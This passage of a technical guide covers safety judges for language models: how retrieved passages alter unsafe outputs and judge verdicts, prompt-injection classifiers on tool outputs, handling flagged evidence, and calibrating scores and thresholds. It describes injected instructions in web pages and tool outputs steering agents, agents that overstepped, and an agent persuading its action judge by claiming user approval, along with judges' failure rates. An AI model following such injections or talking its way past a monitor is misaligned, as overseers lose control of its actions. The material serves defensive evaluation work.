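The groups are only as reliable as the two verdicts used to form them. Requiring two judges to agree reduces false alarms but lets more unsafe documents count as safe. If safe documents had no effect and unsafe documents wrongly labelled safe caused the whole rise from 0.3% to 7.9%, about a quarter of the sets labelled safe would have to be unsafe. The team checked a sample by hand and found that the pair of judges worked well, so an error that large is unlikely.

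Mistakes in the response labels are harder to rule out. If Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, those errors would make up more than half of the 75 cases. It flagged few responses written without documents, but this is only partly reassuring, because a plain refusal is easier to recognise as safe than a long answer about a sensitive subject. Someone should read a sample of these cases before attributing them to the answering model.

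An and colleagues read a sample of responses. In some, the model had used harmless information for a harmful purpose, as in the GPS example. In others, it had added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. The team suspects that a request to summarise sources differs too much from the examples used in safety training.

A later study found a weaker effect. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves instead of relying on a search. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions in four conditions and counted a response as unsafe if at least two of three guard models flagged it. They also measured how often each model answered correctly:

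| Documents supplied | Correct answers to harmful questions, range across models |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 26% |
| One contains the answer | 41% to 91% |
| On the topic, without the answer | 4% to 19% |
| Random and harmless | 0.3% to 3% |

All five models gave unsafe responses most often when a document contained the answer. When the documents were only on the topic, the rates for three models returned to roughly their original level or fell below it. Phi-4's rate rose slightly, and only Qwen 2.5's rose clearly. The two studies may disagree partly because they define a safe document differently. A Wikipedia paragraph can answer a harmful question so neutrally that both judges in the earlier study pass it, whereas the later study deliberately removed the document with the answer.

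Random documents produced the safest responses, but often because the model couldn't find the answer. Without documents, Phi-4 refused a question about a method of causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful. With random documents, it replied that the documents only covered gardening and plants. A judge would label both replies safe, but the second is little evidence that the model would refuse if it had the right document. Gemma's low rate in the earlier study is similarly explained by its frequent failure to find information in its documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

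### How retrieved passages change a judge's verdict

Retrieved passages can affect the judge as well as the answering model. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and the two general gpt-oss models, which they prompted to act as judges. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and had each judge score every query twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages added. A flip is a case in which the two verdicts differ, and the flip rate is:

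flip rate = number of texts whose verdict changes / number of texts

Researchers can calculate the flip rate without knowing the correct labels. It measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a flip may correct a mistake or introduce one.

In the second part of the experiment, eight models wrote 54,179 responses based on the passages. The judges scored each response twice, first with the query alone and then with the query and its passages. The response stayed the same, so any change in verdict came from adding the passages.

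| | Judging queries | Judging responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five judges | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% |
| Source of the correct labels | All the queries were harmful | 150 flips labelled by hand |

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable judge of queries. It changed its verdict on 24% of them, and about 90% of those changes were from right to wrong. Out of 1,000 harmful queries, it would miss about 216 that it had caught before and catch about 24 that it had missed, so about 192 more would get through.

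The 64% figure is less certain because it comes from only 30 flips per judge, and the judges differed widely. For Llama Guard 3, 10 of the 30 flips went from right to wrong, so the passages corrected more of its verdicts than they made wrong. For Llama Guard 4, 24 of the 30 flips went from right to wrong.

The number of passages made little difference to the flip rate. A single passage caused most of the flips, and going from one to eight raised the smaller gpt-oss model's flip rate on responses only from 12.4% to 15.5%. However, adding passages could increase the share of flips that went from right to wrong. For Llama Guard 4 on queries, that share rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

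The relevance of the retrieved passages also had a modest effect. When the team replaced them with random ones, flip rates on responses fell by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for four of the five judges. On queries, random passages made three judges more stable and two less stable. A different search method lowered most flip rates, but many flips remained.

The team also tested 1,569 harmless queries that sound harmful. Verdicts flipped in about 14% of cases, but only a third of these flips went from right to wrong, and most of the others removed a false alarm. Together with the results on harmful queries, this suggests that encyclopedia text pushes a judge towards rating queries "safe" whether or not they are. The wording of the judge's prompt and deliberate attacks can also make verdicts unstable, but the encyclopedia passages came from an ordinary search.

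She et al. tried two remedies. The first was setting the larger gpt-oss model to its highest reasoning effort, which lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on responses. They left out the smaller gpt-oss model because it ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases. The second was a prompt telling the judge to ignore retrieved passages. This lowered the flip rate for all five response judges but only three of the five query judges. It also increased the proportion of right-to-wrong flips for four of the five query judges. Removing the passages from the judge's input should work better than asking the judge to ignore them.

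Scoring a query separately from the retrieved passages is easy. In the deepset pipeline, for example, a developer could move the judge ahead of the prompt builder, so that it scores only the question, and check the passages separately.

### What the response judge should see

It is harder to decide whether a response judge should see the evidence. The experiment on responses favours hiding it from most of the judges tested. But She and colleagues assume that the retrieved passages never change whether a response is safe, which isn't always true. If a user asks which of two retrieved methods would work and the model replies "the second one", a judge that hasn't seen the passages can't tell what the model recommended.

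Agents raise the same problem, because an action can look normal until one knows what prompted it. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge that sees only an agent's next tool call can't detect that a poisoned web page led to it. Their design also gives the judge the agent's recent reasoning. In doubtful cases, it checks whether the call came from the user's intentions or from an injected instruction.

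But a judge that sees the injected text may flag everything that follows it. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,220 tool calls from agents, 352 of them unsafe. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, caught all 352, but its accuracy of 55.7% means that it also flagged about 62% of the safe calls. The team concludes that many judges react to an injection in the history even if the agent has ignored it. Qwen3Guard, a guard model for conversations, caught only 1.7% of the unsafe calls.

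The judge that Mou and colleagues trained caught 89.5% of the unsafe calls and, by the same calculation, flagged about 7% of the safe ones. It must first decide whether the user's request is harmful, then whether the proposed call is connected to an attack, and finally whether the call is safe. Showing a judge the evidence seems to work better when the judge has been trained to connect that evidence to the action.

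Showing a judge the agent's own explanations is also risky. Anthropic removes them from what its action judge reads because an agent could persuade the judge, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action (quoted in the security weblog mbgsec, 2026).

### The cost of judging many documents

A judge that checks each document separately has a chance to make a mistake on every one. Let a be the judge's false positive rate and n the number of safe documents. The judge passes one document with probability 1 - a. If its mistakes are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 - a)^n, so the probability that it flags at least one is:

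1 - (1 - a)^n

If a judge has a false positive rate of 1% and a request retrieves 20 safe documents, the chance that the judge wrongly removes at least one of them is 1 - 0.99^20, or about 18%.

| False positive rate | 5 documents | 20 documents | 50 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 92.3% |

If each request retrieves 20 documents, a developer who wants false flags to affect 1% of requests would need a judge that wrongly flags only about one safe document in 2,000.

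In practice, the judge's mistakes aren't fully independent, because documents on the same subject or from the same website tend to share the features that misled it. False alarms then affect fewer requests, but each affected request loses several documents. If the verdicts on a request's 20 documents always agreed, a judge with a 1% false alarm rate would affect only 1% of requests, but it would remove all of their evidence.

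Data from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) can be used to check the formula. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated banking, travel and office work. No attacker had touched the 339 outputs, so every flag was a false positive. The second version of ProtectAI's judge flagged 30.1% of them. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task, the formula predicts at least one flag in 71% of tasks, and the actual figure was 69.1%. For PIGuard, the formula also predicts 71%, but the actual figure was 59.8%. Some of that gap is probably because flags cluster in the same tasks. The rest would come from using the average number of outputs, which makes the prediction too high when some tasks have many more outputs than others.

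A developer could avoid the repeated risk by joining all the documents and judging them together. This also needs only one run of the judge and could catch an instruction that an attacker has split between two documents. Twenty separate runs in sequence would take about a second at the speed reported for SingGuard-NSFA, though a system could run them at the same time. However, a joint verdict doesn't identify the bad document, and the judge may miss a short injection in a long text. Liu judged every output alone, and She et al. always joined the passages to the query, so neither study compares the two arrangements. Separate checks seem the better default when the system can discard a single document, because a mistake then does less harm.

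### Judges for tool outputs

Some judges that screen tool outputs are small classifiers trained to detect prompt injections. Liu tested fifteen of them on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu made the unsafe outputs by planting attack texts in the data the tools returned. The false positive rates below use each judge's default threshold, but the detection rates use a threshold at which the judge flags 1% of safe outputs.

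| Judge | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
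| ProtectAI, version 2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The best judges do well on both benchmarks, but the results for Sheltron and Prismor show that a single benchmark can be misleading. The detection rates are also optimistic. Liu used fixed attack texts, but an attacker who knew the judge could adapt to it. Liu also chose each threshold using the same safe outputs as the test, which a developer can't do in advance.

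False positive rates were more predictable than detection rates, since judges that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. However, false positive rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to those on tool outputs. ProtectAI's judge flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but a far larger share of tool outputs. Developers should therefore measure false alarms on outputs from the tools their agent will use, which takes little effort because it requires no attacks.

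Many of the wrongly flagged outputs looked ordinary. For example, PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a banking tool's record with the message "Password updated." The format seems to be part of the reason. When Liu removed the field names from a larger set of AgentDojo outputs, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of detection at the default threshold. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labeling the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

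Harmless text can also resemble an attack. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that combined defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrievals, mostly because of instruction-like language, such as that in technical documentation about system commands. *Safety Reconstructed* reports a similar problem with user prompts. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts that contained one phrase typical of an injection and 10.6% of those that contained three. An assistant for programmers is therefore likely to trigger more of these false alarms than a travel assistant.

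Liu also tested two prompted judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each was given the user's request and prompted to decide whether the tool output was meant to make the assistant do something else. They caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks, which was fewer than the best small classifiers caught, and they took more compute to run.

The wording of that question may have limited what they could find. On another benchmark, one of the prompted judges caught 61% to 69% of attacks that planted harmful code but only 1% of those that altered how the assistant answered the user, for example by making it reply in code. The prompt asked about actions, and Liu didn't test other wordings. A developer who cares about altered answers should probably ask about them explicitly and check how many more harmless outputs the judge flags.

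### What to do with flagged evidence

The formula gives the chance of at least one false alarm, but the harm depends on what the system does next. With 20 safe documents and a false positive rate of 1%, 18% of requests fail if any flag stops the request. If the system drops only the flagged document, and just one of the 20 contains the answer, it loses that answer in 1% of requests. Dropping a document usually does much less harm when several others contain the same information.

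An agent often has no substitute for a tool output. If the judge removes the only record of a bank balance, the agent can't finish the job. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reports that, with no attack under way, an agent completed 61.9% of its tasks without a defence and 39.2% with a small injection classifier. The classifier also reduced the success rate of the strongest of three attacks from 26.5% to 4.1%. But an agent that rarely meets an attack would complete fewer of its everyday tasks in exchange for protection it seldom needed.

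The judge can also remove the suspicious part and pass on the rest. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a prompt for such a judge, which receives the user's task and the tool output and returns a cleaned version. Lin and colleagues use a similar step that keeps facts and deletes commands. They also label each piece of text with its source and trust level, so later checks can be stricter about anything that followed a flagged document. Cleaning preserves more evidence than discarding the whole text, but the judge may delete something the user needed, such as the commands in an installation guide.

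Another option is to let the agent continue with an explanation of the problem. Mou and colleagues compared this with stopping the task whenever their judge flagged a proposed action. The results for a GPT-4o agent under attack on AgentDojo were:

| Response to a flag | Attacker's tasks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
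| Explain the problem and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Explaining the problem to the agent gave almost the same protection as stopping the task, and twice as many tasks were completed. The comparison is imperfect because the system that stopped tasks also screened inputs with Prompt Guard 2, which may have stopped some tasks unnecessarily. The content of the explanation also mattered on another benchmark, where attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received the judge's full analysis and 26% when it received only the safety rating.

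In Claude's auto mode, which lets the agent act without asking the user to approve each step, Anthropic uses a probe to scan tool outputs. When an output looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the system adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. A false alarm does little harm because the agent still has the document. But a real injection also reaches the agent, so the system needs another judge to check each action before it happens.

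According to figures mbgsec quotes, this action judge had a false positive rate of 0.4% on a sample of 10,000 from real traffic. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped (about nine cases, so the rate is a rough estimate) and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The formula for documents applies to actions too. If errors were independent, an agent that took 100 harmless actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block, even at a rate of 0.4%.

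## Calibrating the score and choosing the threshold

An operator needs to know whether nine in ten texts that score 0.9 are really unsafe, and how high a score must be before the system acts. These are separate questions. If a judge gives every unsafe text a score of 0.51 and every safe text a score of 0.50, a threshold of 0.51 separates them perfectly, even though the scores are useless as probabilities. Another judge might give every text a score of 0.001 on a service where one text in a thousand is unsafe. Its scores would match the true rate exactly, but no threshold could separate the unsafe texts from the safe ones.

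According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's free moderation model returns both a yes-or-no flag and a score for each harm category. A developer can therefore ignore the flags and set a separate threshold for each category's score.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence in its verdicts matches how often they are correct. A score of 0.9 means 90% confidence in "unsafe", and a score of 0.1 means 90% confidence in "safe". If a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

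The most common measure in deep learning is expected calibration error, or ECE, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m, N is the total number of verdicts, acc_m is the share of verdicts in the bin that are correct, and conf_m is the average confidence of all verdicts in the bin. The invented example below has 100 verdicts, all in three bins.

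| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap in points | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 10 | 65% | 60% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 80% to 90% | 20 | 85% | 70% | 15 | 3.0 |
| 90% to 100% | 70 | 98% | 80% | 18 | 12.6 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 16.1%. The judge is overconfident in every bin, and the top bin matters most because it holds most of the verdicts.

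A low ECE can hide calibration errors that offset each other, because each bin mixes "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. Suppose a judge calls 50 texts unsafe and 50 safe, always with 95% confidence. If all of its "safe" verdicts and 45 of its "unsafe" verdicts are correct, it is right 95% of the time and its ECE is zero, but only 90% of its "unsafe" verdicts are correct. An operator who plans to act on the "unsafe" verdicts should check their calibration separately.

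The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the outcome, which is 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a safe one. A safe text adds 0.81 to the sum if the judge scores it 0.9, but only 0.36 if the judge scores it 0.6. Unlike ECE, the Brier score doesn't use bins, and it also measures how well the judge separates safe texts from unsafe ones. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses both measures to test a judge that estimates risk from only the opening of a reply, so that the system can intervene before the answering model finishes an unsafe reply.

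### How well calibrated judges are

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (ICLR 2025), the early work on this question. They read the logits of each model's two answer words and converted them to probabilities with the same formula Shieldstral uses. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Researchers usually consider an ECE above 10% poor.

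The classifiers were usually overconfident. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Calibration error also varied greatly between datasets. For Llama Guard, it was 9.0% on the dataset OpenAI published with its first moderation classifier and 68.1% on the harmful requests in HarmBench, most of which Llama Guard probably called safe with high confidence.

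Liu and colleagues also tested prompts that attackers had disguised to get past a model's safeguards. WildGuard classified these with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. The team sees this calibration error as a reason to doubt the reliability of WildGuard's verdicts in a real product.

Most of that 34.9% ECE must come from underconfidence, though, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most about 13% of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. That leaves at least 21 points for underconfidence. WildGuard seems to have given many of the disguised prompts it caught scores not far above 0.5, so an operator who raised the threshold to reduce false alarms could have missed many of them.

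*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) later covered prompted judges too. Hu gave six general models the same set of about 1,400 texts, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. Each model had to choose whether to flag each text, and Hu computed its confidence from the logits of the two options.

| Prompted judge | False positive rate | False negative rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
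| OLMo 2 (7B) | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% |
| Mistral (7B) | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% |

OLMo has nearly the lowest calibration error in the table even though it missed more than half of the harmful texts. It was often wrong but also less confident. Llama flagged most of the safe texts with high confidence, so almost all of its error came from them. Its ECE was 73% on the safe texts and 3% on the harmful ones.

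All six general models were overconfident. Their training as assistants may partly explain this, since *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports evidence that training on human preferences can make a model's output probabilities less calibrated.

Hu also tested four guard models on six of the benchmarks. On the benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, the guard models had an average ECE of 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general models. They also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

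A prompted judge can also write down its confidence, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. In Hu's tests, these written ratings were better calibrated than the logits for all six general models, but the logits were better at separating wrong verdicts from right ones. The logits are therefore the better choice for an operator who wants to send doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

When Hu removed the least confident half of the verdicts, as if to send them to a person for review, Gemma's good ranking cut its error rate from 17.3% on all the texts to 8.4% on the remaining half. OLMo's low ECE did not help to find its mistakes, and it was still wrong on 24.7% of the remaining texts.

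Newer guard models are still miscalibrated, but less so. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an ECE of 13.84% for Qwen3Guard and 8.75% for its own model, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the text is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. Its score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, rather than a directly predicted label.

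The LLaDA-Guard paper argues that this method makes the model account for the whole text, while an ordinary guard model can learn to react to a few suspicious words. In the paper's examples, several guard models were shown prompts one piece at a time. The ordinary models' confidence jumped when the phrase "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse the verdict. Reacting to a few words is a plausible cause of overconfidence, but the examples are illustrations and the ECE figures come from the developers' own tests.

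### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a judge's logits by a single number, T, before converting them to a score:

s = exp(z_yes / T) / (exp(z_yes / T) + exp(z_no / T))

A T above 1 moves every score closer to 0.5, and a T below 1 moves every score further away. With logits of 2.1 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no", the ordinary score is 0.80. If T is 2, the logits become 1.05 and 0.35, and the score falls to 0.67.

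To find T, a developer needs the judge's logits and a set of labelled texts that the judge didn't see in training. The developer computes the scores at different values of T and keeps the value with the lowest average negative log-likelihood. The negative log-likelihood for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to the correct label. At 99% confidence, a correct verdict adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 4.6, so a judge that makes many confident mistakes gets a high T. The developer should then measure the ECE on other labelled texts, because the result on the texts used for fitting will be too favourable.

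Temperature scaling can't change which of two texts has the higher score, because dividing every gap between the two logits by the same positive number keeps the gaps in the same order. A gap of zero stays at zero, so verdicts don't change at a threshold of 0.5, but they can at any other threshold. With a T of 3, for example, a score of 0.90 becomes about 0.68, so a developer using a threshold of 0.90 would have to lower it to that value to keep flagging the same texts.

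Hu fitted a temperature for each general model on half of the texts and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and they reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama still flagged 85% of the safe texts, but with less confidence.

Liu and colleagues found much smaller gains. They fitted the temperatures on XSTest, a small benchmark built around harmless prompts that sound harmful, and applied them to all the other datasets. The average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine guard models, from 22.7% to 19.4% for Llama Guard, for example, but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge. The average ECE on prompts hardly changed for most models.

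The two studies tested different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the difference is probably because Hu used the same kinds of text for fitting and testing. A developer should fit the temperature on texts from the product where the judge will run, even if that means labelling a few hundred of them.

### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labelled texts. The developer gives the judge a text with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as a bias. To correct a verdict, the developer divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the blank text, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

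When Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard a single space as input, it rated the space 75.5% safe and 24.5% unsafe. Suppose it then rates a real prompt 60% safe and 40% unsafe. Dividing the prompt's ratings by those for the space gives 0.60 / 0.755 = 0.79 for "safe" and 0.40 / 0.245 = 1.63 for "unsafe". After rescaling these to add up to 100%, the prompt is rated 67% unsafe, so the verdict changes from safe to unsafe.

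For a judge with two labels, this correction flags a text if and only if its unsafe score is higher than the blank text's. Moving the threshold to the blank text's score would give the same verdicts. Llama Guard's threshold would drop from 50% to 24.5%. WildGuard rated a space 99.5% safe, so it would flag anything with an unsafe score above 0.5%. This correction doesn't change the order of the texts either.

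The judge's preference for "safe" may not be a bias. A blank message is harmless, so rating it 99.5% safe is arguably correct. The correction treats that rating as an error and makes the judge much stricter.

This helps explain the results on prompts, where contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of five of the six guard models. The table shows its effect on two of them. The requests in SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench are all harmful, while the other two datasets also contain safe prompts.

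| Dataset | Llama Guard 2, before | Llama Guard 2, after | WildGuard, before | WildGuard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 26.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| HarmBench | 30.3% | 14.8% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13.7% | 39.4% | 33.8% | 58.7% |
| ToxicChat | 15.9% | 22.8% | 19.8% | 39.0% |
| **Average of all seven datasets** | 22.9% | 20.0% | 14.4% | 24.1% |

A stricter judge will look better on a dataset with only harmful prompts, even if it is no better at recognising harm. Without two such datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, Llama Guard 2's average would have worsened, rising from 20.7% to 22.0%. Llama Guard and the stricter version of Aegis Guard, NVIDIA's guard model, would still have improved. The method is easy to try, but it is risky to adopt without labelled texts to check the result. A developer who has those texts could use temperature scaling instead.

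When the models classified responses, contextual calibration lowered the average error for only two of the nine. MD-Judge's average error rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model's bias on a blank text is a poor estimate of its bias on a long exchange.

In another experiment that supports this explanation, they kept the user's prompt but replaced the reply with a single space. Llama Guard 3 rated the blank reply 62.9% safe on average after a safe prompt and 16.4% safe after an unsafe one. Because the bias depends on the prompt, a single correction can't remove it.

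The team also tried batch calibration, which estimates the bias from the judge's average output on a batch of unlabelled texts. On prompts, it did worse than contextual calibration for most models. If every text in the batch is harmful, the average output will lean towards "unsafe" and the correction will push the scores towards "safe". WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench rose from 6.3% to 30.6%. In a product where nearly all the traffic is safe, the correction would probably make the judge too strict.

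### Three ways to set a threshold

An operator can set the threshold by first choosing what share of ordinary traffic the judge may flag. The operator then scores a sample of that traffic and places the threshold so that the chosen share of texts scores at or above it. For a flag rate of 0.1% and a sample of 100,000 exchanges, the threshold is the 100th highest score. This method needs no labeled texts. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of Anthropic's stronger judge this way.

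Estimating a low flag rate requires a large sample. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, a rate of 0.1% means only ten flagged exchanges, and the true rate could easily be half as high or nearly twice as high. Setting a flag rate limits the number of refusals or reviews but doesn't guarantee that the judge catches anything harmful. If 0.1% of exchanges are harmful and the judge flags 0.05%, it must miss at least half of the harmful ones.

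If misses are the greater concern, the operator can set a target sensitivity and use labelled unsafe texts to find the threshold that meets it. With 200 texts and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 180th highest score. If new unsafe texts resemble the labelled ones, the true sensitivity is probably between 86% and 94%. The operator also needs safe texts to estimate how many false alarms the threshold would cause. The main difficulty is finding the right unsafe texts, since a collection of known attacks can't include attacks nobody has discovered yet.

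The operator can also compare the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a text is unsafe, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Passing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. Operators will rarely know the exact ratio, but even a rough estimate can show that 0.5 is far too high for weapons and perhaps too low for mild insults.

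Only the cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. The other two methods depend only on the order of the scores. If every score were squared, the 100th highest would still belong to the same text. The cost rule compares each score with a fixed number, so miscalibrated scores can lead to wrong decisions.

Overconfidence does the most damage when the threshold is far from 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a judge gives a text a score of 0.02, so the system passes it. If correcting the judge's overconfidence requires a temperature T of 3, the corrected score is 0.21, and the system should have flagged the text.

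The cost rule is therefore harder to use with a commercial moderation service. Liu and colleagues left such services out of their study because the services' scores cannot simply be read as probabilities. A developer can still set a flag rate or a sensitivity target for such a service, but to use the cost rule, they would first have to label a sample of texts and count how many are unsafe at each score level.

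Whichever method an operator chooses, the judge's ranking of texts limits the result. If the judge scores a harmful text below most safe ones, any threshold low enough to catch it will also flag most safe texts. *Safety Reconstructed* cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics. For a given false positive rate, the best test divides a text's probability among unsafe texts by its probability among safe ones, then applies a threshold to that ratio. LLaDA-Guard's score estimates the logarithm of this ratio. The guarantee holds only for the exact probabilities, which nobody knows for real text, so the theorem doesn't show that LLaDA-Guard ranks texts better than other judges do.

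### When harm is rare

In the worked example for Llama Guard 3, 10% of the texts were unsafe and more than half of the flags were wrong. When unsafe texts are much rarer, even a false positive rate of 1% can be too high. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 0.1% are unsafe. A judge with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of the 1,000 unsafe exchanges and misses 100. The number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate on the other 999,000.

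| False positive rate | Unsafe exchanges flagged | Safe exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.05% | 900 | 500 | 64% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. The judge's accuracy is 99.0%, below the 99.9% a judge would get by never flagging anything.

The table keeps the sensitivity at 90% to show the effect of the false positive rate alone. In practice, raising a judge's threshold usually lowers its sensitivity too. Suppose a higher threshold reduces the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% and the sensitivity from 90% to 70%. The service avoids about 9,490 false alarms but misses another 200 unsafe exchanges. The change is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 47 times as harmful as a false alarm.

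Measuring such a low false positive rate takes many safe texts. A judge with a rate of 0.05% would wrongly flag about ten of 20,000 safe texts. Hu's test has only about 700 safe texts, so this judge would most likely flag none of them, and a judge with twice the rate might also flag none. Most public benchmarks are too small to distinguish between these two rates.

Hu takes the rarity of harm into account with a formula for the average cost per text, where π is the base rate and λ is the cost of a miss relative to that of a false alarm:

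R = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × false negative rate

If 1% of the texts are harmful and misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo's weighted error is 0.10 and the larger Qwen model's is 0.19. By the same formula, flagging nothing gives only 0.01. Hu concludes that OLMo is the better choice when harmful content is rare, but a miss would have to count about 21 times as much as a false alarm before OLMo became better than no judge at all. Neither model is ready for such traffic at its default threshold. The operator would need to set a much higher threshold and measure both error rates again.

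The base rate also affects calibration. If a developer fits a temperature on a test set that is half harmful, the scores will be too high for a product where harm is rare. To correct them, the developer can convert each score to odds and multiply by the odds of harm in the live traffic. For example, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If 0.1% of the live traffic is harmful, the odds of harm are 1 to 999, and the product is 9 to 999. The probability that the text is harmful is then about 0.9%.

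This large correction assumes that the safe and unsafe texts in the product resemble their counterparts in the test. LLaDA-Guard's developers also assume equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts when they convert its score to a probability. An operator who uses the cost rule should correct for the base rate before applying the threshold. Even if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the corrected probability in this example would fall just below the 1% threshold.

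Tests on live data avoid some of these problems. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse and scores each one to guide human reviewers (The Indian Express, *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, 2026). In a test on production images, reviewers confirmed 72% of its flags as previously unknown abuse material (El Observador, *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*). A higher figure from a test set with a larger share of abuse images would have been a poor guide to the reviewers' workload.

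OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing system. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the new classifier could reduce the number of images for review by 48% while finding about the same number of abusive images. If the old system flagged 1,000 images, the new one would flag 520, and at 72% precision about 374 of those would show abuse. If the old system found the same 374, its precision was about 37%, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

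Comparing two classifiers at roughly equal detection is a fair way to choose between them, because neither can have fewer false alarms simply by flagging less. But the comparison doesn't measure either classifier's sensitivity. Measuring that would require reviewers to examine a sample of the images that neither classifier flagged.

### Recalibrating after a change

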